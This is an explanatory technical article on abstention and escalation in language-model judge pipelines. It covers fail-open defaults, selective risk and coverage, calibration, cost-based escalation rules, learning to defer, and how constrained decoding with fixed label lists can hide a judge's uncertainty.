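# Abstention and escalation in automated model judgments

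## What does it mean for a model judge to abstain or escalate?

A model judge is a language model that returns a decision about an input, such as a grade for an answer, a label for a piece of content or a preference between two candidates. Companies use judges in automated pipelines because there is too much material for people to read. Every judge gets some cases wrong, and some of those cases show warning signs beforehand, such as a missing fact or an ambiguous rule. Abstention and escalation are ways to respond to these signs. A judge abstains when it returns an output with no verdict on the case. The surrounding software escalates when it sends the case to another judge, which may be a stronger model or a person. The two often occur together.

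### One reply through the pipeline

Suppose a company sends 10,000 customer-support replies a day. Before each reply goes out, a judge compares it with a written policy and labels it "complies" or "violates". One rule forbids staff to promise a refund more than 30 days after purchase unless a supervisor has approved it. A customer complains about a kettle ordered 34 days ago, and the draft reply promises a refund.

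The software first assembles the input: the policy, the customer's message, the draft, and an instruction to answer with one of the two labels. The judge returns text, such as the label "violates" with a confidence of 0.62. Confidence is a number that should rise with the chance that the verdict is right. It may come from the model's internal probabilities, its own stated estimate, or repeated runs. More code then extracts the label, sends replies that comply, and holds those that violate. The kettle reply is hard to judge because whether it breaks the rule depends on a supervisor's approval, and nothing in the input shows whether the supervisor gave it.

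Mozilla.ai's documentation page *gpt-oss-safeguard* describes a similar judge, built on an OpenAI model. The model receives the user's policy as its standing instructions and the text to check as a message. It reasons about the text and ends its answer with VIOLATION or SAFE. The code around the model converts that word into a true-or-false field named "valid". It leaves the score field empty because the model doesn't produce a calibrated probability, so a developer who wants a confidence score has to get it another way.

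### Verdicts, abstentions, escalations and failures

Four things can happen to the kettle reply. The judge may return a verdict, right or wrong. It may abstain, for instance by answering "cannot tell" where the instructions allow that. The pipeline may escalate the reply to a fallback judge, the model or person that decides escalated cases. Or the call may fail because the server times out, the output breaks off halfway, or the judge returns a label that is not on the allowed list, such as "probably fine".

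The operator learns something about the reply from an abstention, but usually learns only about the servers from a timeout. Retrying therefore makes sense after a timeout, but much less after an abstention, because asking again until the model gives a verdict ignores the warning. Either can lead to escalation, and so can a verdict, as when the code passes on "violates" at 0.62 because the minimum is 0.80. If an abstention isn't escalated, the reply remains undecided, but something must still happen to it. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) makes the same point about automated decisions in general, that somebody eventually has to decide every case, whether or not the model does. If nobody has planned for this, a default in the code determines what happens to the reply.

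Suppose the developer wrote a rule that holds a reply if the label equals "violates" and otherwise sends it. The rule works as long as the judge always returns one of its two labels. If the judge returns "cannot tell", or the check times out and returns nothing, the rule sends the reply. Engineers call this failing open. If replies arrive at an even rate, one in ten breaks the policy, and the judge is down for an hour, about 417 replies go out unchecked, and about 42 of them are violations. Meanwhile, the number of violations on the operator's dashboard drops, which looks like an improvement. Sending a reply the judge abstained on is probably worse than sending one it never checked, because a good judge abstains on doubtful replies, which are likely to break the policy more often than average.

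Some widely available products are documented to fail open. OpenAI's Guardrails library wraps model calls in safety checks. According to its *Quickstart*, a check that cannot run returns "tripwire_triggered=False" by default, the same value as a check that ran and found nothing, and the program continues. OpenAI's example of such a failure is an invalid model name, so a typo in a configuration file could disable a check while every request appears to pass. OpenAI calls this default "Fail-Safe Mode"; a stricter setting raises an exception instead. Microsoft documents similar behaviour for the content filter in its Azure AI Foundry service. If the filter is down or too slow, the request still completes unfiltered and returns status code 200, as an ordinary success does. The only sign that no filtering took place is an error message in one field of the response.

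This design is defensible where an interruption would do more harm than an unchecked output. It is harder to defend for refund promises, which can usually wait an hour. The Mozilla.ai code instead fails closed. When it finds no verdict in the judge's output, it sets "valid" to false and adds a flag for the parsing failure. That protects the customer, but a program that reads only the "valid" field will count garbled output as a policy violation, so a rise in formatting errors will look like a rise in staff misconduct. A pipeline avoids both errors if it records the type of outcome in a separate field and has an explicit rule for each type.

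### Coverage, selective risk and the curve between them

Where verdicts carry a confidence, the operator can set a threshold. The pipeline accepts verdicts at or above the threshold and escalates the rest. Two quantities describe the result, and El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, gave them their standard definitions. Coverage is the share of cases on which the pipeline accepts the judge's own verdict. Selective risk is the error rate among those accepted verdicts. For a sample of *n* cases, let *g* be 1 if the pipeline accepts the verdict on a case and 0 if not, and let *e* be 1 if the verdict is wrong and 0 if it is right. Then

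$$\text{coverage}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i \qquad\qquad \text{selective risk}=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i\,e_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i}$$

The escalation rate is one minus coverage if the pipeline escalates everything it does not accept, including abstentions and failed calls. If the pipeline counts failed calls as passes, the coverage computed from the logs will be too high, because the judge gave no verdict on those cases.

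Suppose people have determined the correct label for each of 1,000 replies. At a threshold of 0.80, the pipeline accepts the judge's verdict on 800 of them, and 24 of those verdicts are wrong. Coverage is 800/1,000, or 80%, and selective risk is 24/800, or 3%. The escalation rate is 20%, which at full volume sends 2,000 replies a day to the fallback judge. The table shows the same invented sample at other thresholds.

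| Threshold | Accepted | Wrong among accepted | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1,000 | 80 | 100% | 8.0% |
| 0.70 | 900 | 45 | 90% | 5.0% |
| 0.80 | 800 | 24 | 80% | 3.0% |
| 0.90 | 600 | 9 | 60% | 1.5% |
| 0.95 | 400 | 4 | 40% | 1.0% |

As the threshold rises, coverage and selective risk both fall, but avoiding each error takes more escalations. Going from no threshold to 0.70 escalates 100 replies and removes 35 wrong verdicts, roughly one for every three escalations. Going from 0.80 to 0.90 escalates another 200 replies and removes 15, about one for every 13. The estimates also become less reliable towards the bottom of the table, where one more error among the 400 accepted replies would raise the risk from 1% to 1.25%.

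The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage for every possible threshold. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, measured such curves for image classifiers. Their network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, mislabeled about 6.5% of the test images when it had to label them all. When a threshold kept about 96% of the test images, the error rate on those images was 4.9%, and when it kept 79%, the rate was 0.9%. We can't use these figures to predict how a language model will do on refund policies, but we can measure its curve the same way.

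An operator can use the curve to find the greatest coverage that keeps selective risk below a fixed limit, as a company that tolerates at most 1% wrong verdicts would. It can also fix the coverage and find the lowest risk, as a company whose reviewers can handle only 2,000 replies a day would. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) treats these as separate problems. Neither number is informative without the other because, as El-Yaniv and Wiener observe, a classifier can avoid all error by rejecting every input.

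Selective risk is also easy to mistake for the error rate of the whole pipeline. The 24 errors are 3% of the accepted replies and 2.4% of all replies, but neither figure includes the fallback judge's errors. If that judge gets 20 of its 200 cases wrong, 44 of the 1,000 replies end up with the wrong label. A plain error count also gives the same weight to sending a forbidden refund promise and holding back a harmless reply. El-Yaniv and Wiener's definition allows any bounded loss, so an operator who cares more about missed violations can give them more weight.

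### Calibration and error ranking

All of this depends on the quality of the confidence numbers, which has two separate aspects, calibration and error ranking. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the observed rate of correct verdicts. For example, about 80% of verdicts with a confidence of 0.80 should be right. Error ranking is how well the numbers place wrong verdicts below right ones. The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the chance that a randomly drawn right verdict has a higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every wrong verdict has lower confidence than every right one.

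Here are two invented judges, each of which labels 1,000 replies and gets 100 wrong.

| Judge | Stated confidence | Verdicts | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 1,000 | 100 | 90% |
| B | 0.99 | 800 | 8 | 99% |
| B | 0.95 | 200 | 92 | 54% |

Judge A is perfectly calibrated but useless for escalation. Every verdict has the same confidence, so its AUROC is 0.5 and any threshold accepts either everything or nothing. Judge B is poorly calibrated, because it reports 95% confidence for a group of verdicts that are right barely more than half the time. Yet when each of its right verdicts is paired with each wrong one, the right verdict has the higher confidence in 81% of pairs and ties in 18%, for an AUROC of 0.90. A threshold of 0.97 gives judge B a coverage of 80% and a selective risk of 1%. But an operator who takes B's confidence at face value and accepts everything "at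 least 95% certain", expecting no more than 5% errors, will accept all 1,000 verdicts, and 10% of them will be wrong.

Relabelling judge B's 0.95 as 0.54 calibrates it and keeps its ranking intact. This kind of relabelling can't help judge A, because equal scores stay equal. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, states the general result that recalibration does not fix ranking errors if it preserves the order of the scores. Geifman and El-Yaniv likewise require only that a confidence signal give a coherent ranking, and one of their comparisons shows how much the ranking matters. On ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, they kept the 60% of images with the highest confidence. When confidence was the network's top output score, 10% of the accepted labels were wrong. When it was based on the variation between repeated runs with parts of the network randomly switched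 off, more than 20% were wrong.

Maganti (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, tested recalibration directly on a model that marks blood vessels in retinal images and hands doubtful pixels to a person. Temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides a model's raw scores by a constant, did not improve the choice of pixels to hand over. This is limited evidence, because the correction also barely changed the calibration error (it stayed at 0.038 for one method and rose from 0.037 to 0.039 for the other). Rabanser's argument from the order of the scores is a better reason to expect no gain. Calibration still matters when an operator compares the expected cost of a mistake with the cost of a review, because the comparison requires a real probability.

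### Where the ideas come from

Three lines of research lie behind these terms. The oldest concerns classifiers with a reject option. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, applied statistical decision theory to worn or badly printed characters, seeking the lowest error rate at a given rejection rate. A second paper by Chow, in 1970, set out the general trade-off between errors and rejections. Chow assumed that the underlying probabilities were known. The second line is selective classification, a name adopted by El-Yaniv and Wiener, who studied what a system can guarantee after learning from a limited sample. They found that even with noise-free labels, a linear classifier that must never err sometimes has to reject everything. Work on guarantees continues, for example in *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk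 Control* (2026). The third line, learning to defer, started with Madras and colleagues, who took into account the judge that receives the rejected case. Earlier methods gave the model a fixed penalty for each case it passed on. Madras and colleagues based the penalty on the next decision-maker's error on that particular case, and showed that the older approach is the special case in which this error is always the same. Deferral in this sense is escalation based on comparing the first judge's likely error with the next judge's.

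## When is handing a case on better than deciding it?

Escalating a case and accepting a wrong verdict both lose time or money. Handing a case on is better when its expected loss is lower than that of deciding it. This comparison gives a simple threshold if the fallback judge is always right, but otherwise the answer also depends on how likely that judge is to be wrong on the case at hand.

### Chow's rule

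Suppose a right verdict costs nothing, a wrong one costs $c_e$, and an escalation costs $c_r$ on every case. If a verdict has a chance $q$ of being wrong, accepting it costs $q\,c_e$ on average. Escalating is cheaper when

$$q\,c_e > c_r, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad q > \frac{c_r}{c_e}.$$

Chow's rule is to escalate a case when the chance of error exceeds the penalty for escalating, $c_r$, divided by the penalty for an error, $c_e$. If the confidence score equals the chance of being right, this means escalating when confidence is below $1-c_r/c_e$. With a penalty of 5 for an error and 1 for a review, the threshold is 0.80. The judge labelled the kettle reply "violates" with a confidence of 0.62, so accepting that verdict carries an average penalty of 0.38 × 5 = 1.90, and a review is better because its penalty is only 1.

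The rule minimises total cost because the total is a sum over cases, and the decision on one reply doesn't change the cost of another. Soen (2025), in *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences*, uses this case-by-case argument to state the rule for any measure of loss and for a model that is already trained. That covers most language-model judges, since few operators train their own. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, add that no other threshold does as well when confidence is perfectly calibrated.

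The earlier sample of 1,000 labelled replies can serve as a check. If an error costs 5, a review costs 1 and reviewers correct every error they see, the total cost is 400 with no threshold, 325 at 0.70, 320 at 0.80 and 445 at 0.90. Of the 100 replies with confidence between 0.70 and 0.80, 21% have wrong verdicts, just above the break-even rate of 20%. Of the 200 replies between 0.80 and 0.90, 15 have wrong verdicts, or 7.5%, so reviewing them costs more than it saves.

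### Unequal costs and the review band

The two possible errors rarely cost the same. Suppose that sending a reply that breaks the policy (a missed violation) costs 50, that holding back a harmless reply (a false flag) costs 5, and that a review still costs 1. Let $p$ be the probability that the reply is a violation. The average cost of each option is

$$\text{send: } 50p \qquad\quad \text{hold: } 5(1-p) \qquad\quad \text{review: } 1.$$

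Reviewing has a lower expected loss than sending when $50p > 1$, that is, when $p > 0.02$. It has a lower expected loss than holding when $5(1-p) > 1$, that is, when $p < 0.80$. The pipeline should therefore send replies with $p$ below 0.02, hold those above 0.80 and review those in between.

The judge needs 98% confidence to clear a reply but only 80% to hold one. A reply with a 5% chance of being a violation gets the verdict "complies" with 95% confidence, but it should still go to a reviewer, because sending it costs 2.50 on average, which is more than a review costs. Without a reviewer, the cheapest policy would be to hold a reply once $p$ exceeds about 0.09, where $5(1-p)$ falls below $50p$. An operator who used 0.80 for both verdicts would send out replies with up to a 20% chance of being violations, at an average cost of up to 10 each.

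Hu (2011), in *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?*, gives the general formulas. With $c_m$ for a missed violation and $c_f$ for a false flag, the band runs from $c_r/c_m$ to $1-c_r/c_f$, and it exists only if

$$c_r < \frac{c_m\,c_f}{c_m+c_f}.$$

Here the limit is 250/55, or about 4.55, which is the expected loss from the judge's best guess when sending and holding are equally bad. If the loss from a review exceeds this limit, guessing is always better. When both errors cause the same loss, the limit is half that loss.

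To apply these thresholds, the pipeline only has to determine which side of each one the probability is on. If it holds every reply with at least an 80% chance of being a violation, it will hold a reply whether that chance is 88% or 96%. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues point this out in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2021), and use it to avoid estimating probabilities at all. They train classifiers that each decide whether a case lies above one cut-off.

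### A reviewer who makes mistakes

So far the reviewer has been perfect. Now suppose the reviewer clears 10% of the violations and flags 10% of the harmless replies. A review then costs 1 for the reviewer's time plus the average cost of these mistakes:

$$1 + 0.1\times 50p + 0.1\times 5(1-p) = 1.5 + 4.5p.$$

Both ends of the band move:

$$50p > 1.5+4.5p \;\Rightarrow\; p > \frac{1.5}{45.5} \approx 0.033$$

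$$5(1-p) > 1.5+4.5p \;\Rightarrow\; p < \frac{3.5}{9.5} \approx 0.37$$

The table gives the average cost of each option at five probabilities.

| $p$ | Send | Hold | Perfect reviewer | Reviewer with 10% errors | Cheapest with the fallible reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 4.95 | 1.00 | 1.55 | send |
| 0.05 | 2.50 | 4.75 | 1.00 | 1.73 | review |
| 0.20 | 10.00 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 2.40 | review |
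| 0.62 | 31.00 | 1.90 | 1.00 | 4.29 | hold |
| 0.90 | 45.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 5.55 | hold |

The upper end of the band falls from 0.80 to 0.37 because most replies there are violations, and each one the reviewer wrongly clears carries a penalty of 50. Holding all the replies there gives a lower total penalty, even though some of them are harmless. If the reviewer got more than about 39% of cases wrong, there would be no band.

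The kettle reply has a $p$ of 0.62, so these figures favour holding it. But 10% is the reviewer's average error rate, and the decision depends on the error rate for this kind of case. The kettle reply is doubtful only because the judge can't see whether a supervisor approved the refund. A reviewer who can open the approval records may hardly ever get such a case wrong. If the reviewer errs on 1% of them, a review costs about 1.33, less than the 1.90 for holding. Review remains the better option as long as the error rate on such cases is below about 2.7%.

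### Learning to defer

Learning to defer builds the comparison between model and expert into training. Madras and colleagues illustrate the need for it with a skin cancer model that does badly on melanomas without pigment and has low confidence on them. Chow's rule would pass these cases to a doctor. If the doctor does even worse on them, the model should decide them despite its low confidence. It should also hand the doctor more of the cases that the doctor judges well.

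Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, put the objective into the form that most later work uses. The "expert" is the fallback judge. Let $h(x)$ be the first judge's verdict on input $x$, $m$ the expert's verdict and $y$ the correct label, and let $r(x)$ be 1 if the system defers and 0 if it does not. The deferral loss is the error rate of the whole system:

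$$L(h,r)=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}[h(x)\neq y]\,\mathbf{1}[r(x)=0]+\mathbf{1}[m\neq y]\,\mathbf{1}[r(x)=1]\big]$$

Each bracketed condition counts as 1 if it holds and 0 if not, so each case adds the error of whoever decides it to the loss. The loss is lowest when the system defers exactly where the expert is more likely to be right than the judge's best label. This version counts all errors equally, so it would defer the kettle reply to a reviewer who is right 90% of the time, because the judge is right only 62% of the time. Under the costs of 50 and 5, though, holding the reply is better. Mozannar and Sontag also give a general version that assigns separate costs to each error and to consulting the expert.

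This loss is hard to minimise directly. Training makes many small changes to a model's weights, each guided by how the loss responds. A small change usually leaves every verdict the same, so the error count stays constant until a verdict flips, and then it jumps. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) describes direct minimisation as intractable for most classes of models because the loss is neither continuous nor differentiable. Researchers therefore train on a smooth substitute called a surrogate loss. *Who Should Predict?* (2023) defines a surrogate as consistent if minimising it over all possible functions also minimises the original loss. An inconsistent surrogate can lead to the wrong deferral rule even with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model.

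Mozannar and Sontag devised the first consistent surrogate for more than two labels. They give the model one extra output, "defer", and convert all its scores into positive shares $s$ that add up to 1. The loss on one example is

$$-\log s_y(x)\;-\;\mathbf{1}[m=y]\,\log s_{\text{defer}}(x).$$

The first term rewards a large share for the correct label. The second rewards a large share for deferring, but applies only when the expert got the example right. For replies like the one in the kettle example, with a reviewer who is right 90% of the time, the shares after ideal training are 0.62/1.90 = 0.33 for "violates", 0.38/1.90 = 0.20 for "complies" and 0.90/1.90 = 0.47 for "defer". The system chooses the option with the largest share, so it defers, as the deferral loss requires.

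This kind of training needs examples with both the correct label and the expert's own verdict. A support team whose reviewers see only escalated replies has no such examples for the replies that weren't escalated, so it would also have to send reviewers a sample of those.

### Training together or adding a rule afterwards

An operator can also add a deferral rule without changing the judge. Madras and colleagues describe a simple version with two cut-offs on an existing model's score, much like the band from 0.02 to 0.80. Its weakness is that it treats two replies with the same score alike, even if the reviewer is reliable on only one of them. A more refined version uses a separate model, trained to predict whether the reviewer will be right, and compares its estimate with the judge's confidence. Mozannar and Sontag accept that this method is also consistent.

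One argument for training the classifier and the deferral rule together is that the classifier can then specialise. In a toy example, the data fall into two groups, and the classifier can only draw a straight line. The expert labels the larger group perfectly, but no straight line separates its classes. A classifier trained alone is fitted to both groups and probably fits neither well. If it is trained with the deferral rule, it can fit the smaller group and leave the larger one to the expert.

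This advantage comes from the limits of the classifier. A model flexible enough to learn the true probabilities should learn the same ones whether or not it can defer to an expert. Consistency describes that ideal case, so it guarantees little about limited models. *Who Should Predict?* showed that earlier consistent surrogates can fail to find a linear classifier and deferral rule that together make no errors, even when such a pair exists. It proposed a surrogate that does find one, a property called realizable consistency, but left open whether that surrogate is also consistent in the ordinary sense. Mao's *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) describes this gap, which Mao, Mohri and Zhong closed in 2024 with surrogates that have both properties. According to *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification* (2026),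 work from 2025 achieved the same for several experts and for both ways of training.

Whether the classifier and the deferral rule are trained together or one after the other may matter less in practice than the theory suggests. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small clothing photographs. When the classifier and the rule were separate networks, the choice changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. Letting them share most of a network and learn together raised accuracy from about 95.5% to 95.9%. An earlier method that adds a rule afterwards reached only 90% to 91%, which suggests that the design of the loss mattered more than the order of training. This is encouraging for anyone who rents a judge model and can't retrain it, although image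 classifiers are only a rough guide to language models.

### Several experts and extra advice

With several fallback judges, the ideal rule hardly changes. The system should find the expert most likely to be right on the case and defer if that expert is more likely to be right than the system's own best label. Training becomes harder because the usual method splits one total among the labels and all the experts. In the kettle example, the judge's 0.62 became a share of 0.33 with one reviewer. With ten reviewers who are each right 90% of the time, the total to divide by is 1 + 10 × 0.90 = 10, and the share falls to 0.062. The shares are still in the correct order, so the loss is still consistent. But Montreuil and colleagues show that examples on which many experts are right also get more weight in training, which can degrade the classifier.

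A proposed remedy gives credit to only one correct expert per example. This lowers the scores of the other correct experts, so an expert favoured early on can permanently displace a specialist. Montreuil and colleagues instead estimate the label probabilities together and each expert's chance of being right separately. In their test on CIFAR-10 photographs with 32 largely redundant simulated experts, the classifier alone reached 90.8% accuracy. Adding the experts raised accuracy to 91.9% with the new method, but lowered it to 71.2% with a poorly suited loss, Mozannar and Sontag's extended to many experts.

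The new method's advantage over other deferral methods is much smaller with real people. On a set of photographs labelled by human annotators, it reached 96.2%, the other deferral methods reached between 94.6% and 96.0%, and the classifier alone reached 89%, so nearly all of the gain came from deferring, whichever method was used. When Montreuil and colleagues added a penalty for consulting experts in the clothing experiments and gradually raised it, the share of cases the system decided itself rose from 77% to 94%, as expected. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) extends the theory to a pool of experts that changes over time, which is closer to a team of reviewers working in shifts.

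Sometimes the next judge needs information beyond the case itself. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) lets the system choose an expert and a source of advice together, before it sees what the source contains. For each expert, the system picks the source with the lowest expected error cost plus fee, with "no source" always an option, and then it compares the experts. A source is worth buying when it cuts the expected error cost by more than its fee. If fetching the supervisor's approval record for the kettle reply costs 0.50 and cuts the reviewer's error rate from 10% to 1%, the total cost of review falls from 4.29 to about 1.83, and review becomes slightly cheaper than holding the reply.

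The same work proves that an obvious way to train such a system, multiplying a loss for choosing the expert by a loss for choosing the source, can be inconsistent. In its example, one expert has an expected loss of 0.10 without advice and 0.90 with it, and another has 0.20 either way, so the best choice is the first expert without advice. One version of the product loss scores each expert by twice the square root of the product of its two expected losses, which gives 0.60 and 0.40. Training with it therefore favors the second expert, because the first expert's score includes a source that nobody would use. The paper's own method avoids this, but its gains over a consistent alternative are modest. Average loss, counting errors and fees, was 0.576 against 0.584 on a fact-checking task and 0.253 against 0.258 on fraud detection.

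### Where the rule fails

All these results take the price of a review, the losses from errors and the relevant probabilities as given, but an operator may be wrong about any of them.

A review costs 1 only while reviewers have time to spare. When a queue builds up, each new escalation delays the others, so its cost rises. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule for a cost that varies from case to case, so the rule can account for this rise. If the cost rises to 4 with a perfect reviewer, the escalation band shrinks from 0.02–0.80 to 0.08–0.20. An operator who keeps the old thresholds will keep escalating cases that are no longer worth reviewing. This problem is worst when the reviewers are people with limited hours.

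Review costs can be measured. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a study of content moderation, multiplies reviewing time by an hourly wage and then tunes the threshold on labelled data. The cost of a missed violation is much more of a guess. Lowering that estimate from 50 to 25 moves the lower threshold from 0.02 to 0.04, while raising it to 100 moves the threshold to 0.01. If most replies comply, a large share of them could fall between those values, so a disagreement about costs could change the reviewers' workload severalfold.

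Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown*, cap the share of cases rejected in each class so that they don't have to specify how serious each kind of error is. On one dataset, an earlier method that capped only the overall rejection rate, at 10%, rejected 30% of the rare class and recognised 46% of the rare cases. Their method rejected less than 10% of each class and recognised 78% of the rare cases. Someone still has to choose the two caps, which seems hard to do without some view of how serious the errors are.

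Wrong probabilities are probably the most serious problem for language-model judges. If a judge reports a 1% chance of a violation when the true chance is 5%, the pipeline sends the reply at an average cost of 2.50, when a review would have cost 1. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and that separate thresholds for each class can do better. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that a constant bias shifts the threshold by the same amount. With a threshold of 0.80, a judge that overstates its confidence by 0.10 accepts verdicts with only a 70% chance of being right.

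In practice, a model's bias in estimating its own accuracy varies with the conditions. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight language models prediction tasks such as loan approval and content moderation, and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from its escalations. The models were overconfident in 66% of 304 combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an inferred accuracy of 80% against an actual 78%. But its estimates were up to 38 points too low in some conditions and up to 27 points too high in others, so no single correction to the threshold would fix the bias.

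The models also decided for themselves whether to escalate, after being told how accurate a simple rule was in cases of the same kind. GPT-5-mini escalated half the time when that accuracy was 53%, and the smaller GPT-5-nano did so when it was 91%. Model size did not predict this threshold. Stating in the prompt that an error is four times as bad as an escalation, which makes 75% the right threshold, had mixed results. The share of correct escalation decisions rose from 65% to 76% for GPT-5-mini, but only from 62% to 64% for Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model. When the models also reasoned more, the shares were 87% for GPT-5-mini and 79% for Qwen. After fine-tuning on worked calculations of whether to escalate, the Qwen model reached 100%, but the prompt supplied the rule's accuracy, so the model only had to do the arithmetic. When the prompt left that figure out, the model made one up, and its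 score fell to about 84%.

*Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) likewise reports that untrained models fail at simple two-way choices even when all the penalties are stated, either because they act on a different probability from the one they gave earlier or because they misapply the penalties. Ordinary code can apply the penalties without error, so it makes sense to leave that step to code rather than the judge. The code still needs a probability from the judge, so the judge has to return more than "complies" or "violates".

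## Do fixed answer lists hide uncertainty?

Many pipelines restrict the judge to a short list of labels, called an enum, because code can act on "violates" but not on a paragraph of discussion. The list ensures that the code receives a label it can handle, but it also prevents the judge from giving any other answer, including "cannot tell" if that isn't listed. How much uncertainty this hides depends on which answers the list omits and which numbers the operator can see besides the label.

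### How the decoder enforces the list

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and a program called the decoder picks one. In constrained decoding, the developer supplies a schema, a formal description of the permitted output. Before each pick, the decoder works out which tokens could still lead to an output that fits the schema. It sets the probability of every other token to zero, which is called masking, and then divides the remaining probabilities by their sum so that they add up to 1 again.

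Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, give the formula. Let $P(s_t)$ be the model's probability for token $s_t$, given the input and everything written so far, and let $V_C$ be the set of permitted tokens. The constrained probability is

$$P_C(s_t)=\frac{P(s_t)\,\mathbf{1}[s_t\in V_C]}{Z_t},\qquad Z_t=\sum_{v\in V_C}P(v).$$

$Z$ is the total probability the model assigned to permitted continuations before the decoder removed the rest. When $Z = 1$, the constraint leaves the model's distribution unchanged.

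Suppose each label is a single token. For the earlier kettle reply, the judge puts a probability of 0.30 on "violates", 0.10 on "complies" and 0.60 on wording that means "cannot tell". The table compares this with a second reply, for which the judge splits all its probability between the two labels.

| Reply | "violates" | "complies" | "cannot tell" | $Z$ | After masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
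| Kettle | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.75 and 0.25 |
| Second reply | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 and 0.25 |

Both replies produce the same output, and only $Z$ distinguishes them. With the cut-offs from the earlier cost example (send below a 2% chance of a violation, hold above 80%), both go to a reviewer, so the lost information does no harm. But if the judge assigns 0.004 to "violates", 0.396 to "complies" and 0.60 to "cannot tell", the chance of a violation after masking is 0.004/0.40, or 1%. The pipeline then sends the reply without review, even though the judge gave "cannot tell" more probability than the other two labels combined.

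Labels of several tokens can cause a further distortion. Suppose "complies" begins with the token "compl", which has a probability of 0.10, but half the time the model would have continued it as "complicated". The complete label then has a probability of only 0.05. Rescaling the complete labels would give 0.86 for "violates" and 0.14 for "complies", but the decoder rescales token by token, so "complies" still gets 0.25. Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, derive the general rule that constrained decoding divides each permitted output's probability by the product of the $Z$ values along its path. An output therefore gains the most when the model would often have continued its early tokens into something not permitted. Labels whose first tokens have no other likely continuation avoid this problem.

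### What hosted interfaces return

An operator who runs an open model can read the probabilities before masking and compute $Z$. An operator who rents a model can see only what the vendor's interface returns. OpenAI's *Structured outputs* promises that a response will not contain an enum value missing from the schema, and its code examples read only the completed object. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* says the mechanism is constrained decoding, and its examples also return the object's text without probabilities. In both sets of examples, the kettle reply would come back as just "violates".

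Open Responses' *Reference Endpoints* (2026), part of a specification for model interfaces, includes an option to return the log-probabilities of the tokens that the decoder picked. These help the operator estimate $Z$ only if the interface computes them before masking. For the kettle reply, the log-probability of "violates" is −1.20 before masking (the natural logarithm of 0.30) and −0.29 after it (the logarithm of 0.75). The later figure gives no information about $Z$. From the earlier one, the operator can tell that $Z$ is at least 0.30, but also needs the probability of "complies" to calculate it exactly.

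A simple test can show whether an interface reports label probabilities from before or after masking. The operator asks for the capital of France, leaves the labels out of the prompt, and permits only "violates" and "complies" as answers. If the chosen label's probability is near zero, it was calculated before masking; if it is substantial, it was calculated after. Verma (2026) notes in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* that vendors' structured-output modes differ in how, and how strictly, they enforce a schema, so the operator should repeat the test for each vendor.

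A model can refuse instead of choosing an answer from the list. OpenAI warns that a response may not match the schema if the model refuses for safety reasons or reaches its token limit, and it lets code detect safety refusals. Anthropic marks refusals with the stop reason "refusal", adds a category and an explanation, and suggests retrying on a fallback model. A refusal shouldn't be read as "cannot tell", because the model might refuse over threats in a customer's message, and that doesn't show whether the refund rule applies. The pipeline should log a refusal as a case without a verdict and escalate it. Refusals won't catch the kettle reply, because it contains nothing objectionable.

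### Does the constraint make verdicts worse?

Researchers disagree about whether constrained decoding lowers accuracy. Reddy and colleagues cite earlier studies that found losses of 10% to 30% under strict formats, which they attribute to low values of $Z$. They measure the distortion at each step as $\log(1/Z)$ and add it up over the output. This distortion is zero when $Z$ is 1 and grows without limit as $Z$ approaches zero.

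In their example, the model must solve $3(2x-1)=81$ for $x$ and give the answer as JSON, a text format for passing data between programs. The output must begin with a brace, but the model would be much more likely to begin with a word such as "Ok", so $Z$ is close to zero from the start. The constrained model answered 27, which is the value of $2x-1$. When it first wrote an unconstrained draft and then filled in the JSON with the draft in view, it correctly answered 14. Across six models and four sets of mathematics and logic problems, drafting first raised average accuracy from 32.9% to 43.5%.

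Nguyen and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons changed the prompt and the output format along with the decoder. If the prompt, the format and any preceding reasoning stay the same, the constraint can't reduce the chance of the right answer $Y^*$:

$$P_C(Y^*)=\frac{P(Y^*)}{Z^*}\;\geq\;P(Y^*).$$

Here $Z^*$ is the product of the $Z$ values along the path of the right answer. It can't exceed 1, so dividing by it never lowers the probability. The proof requires the schema to permit the right answer.

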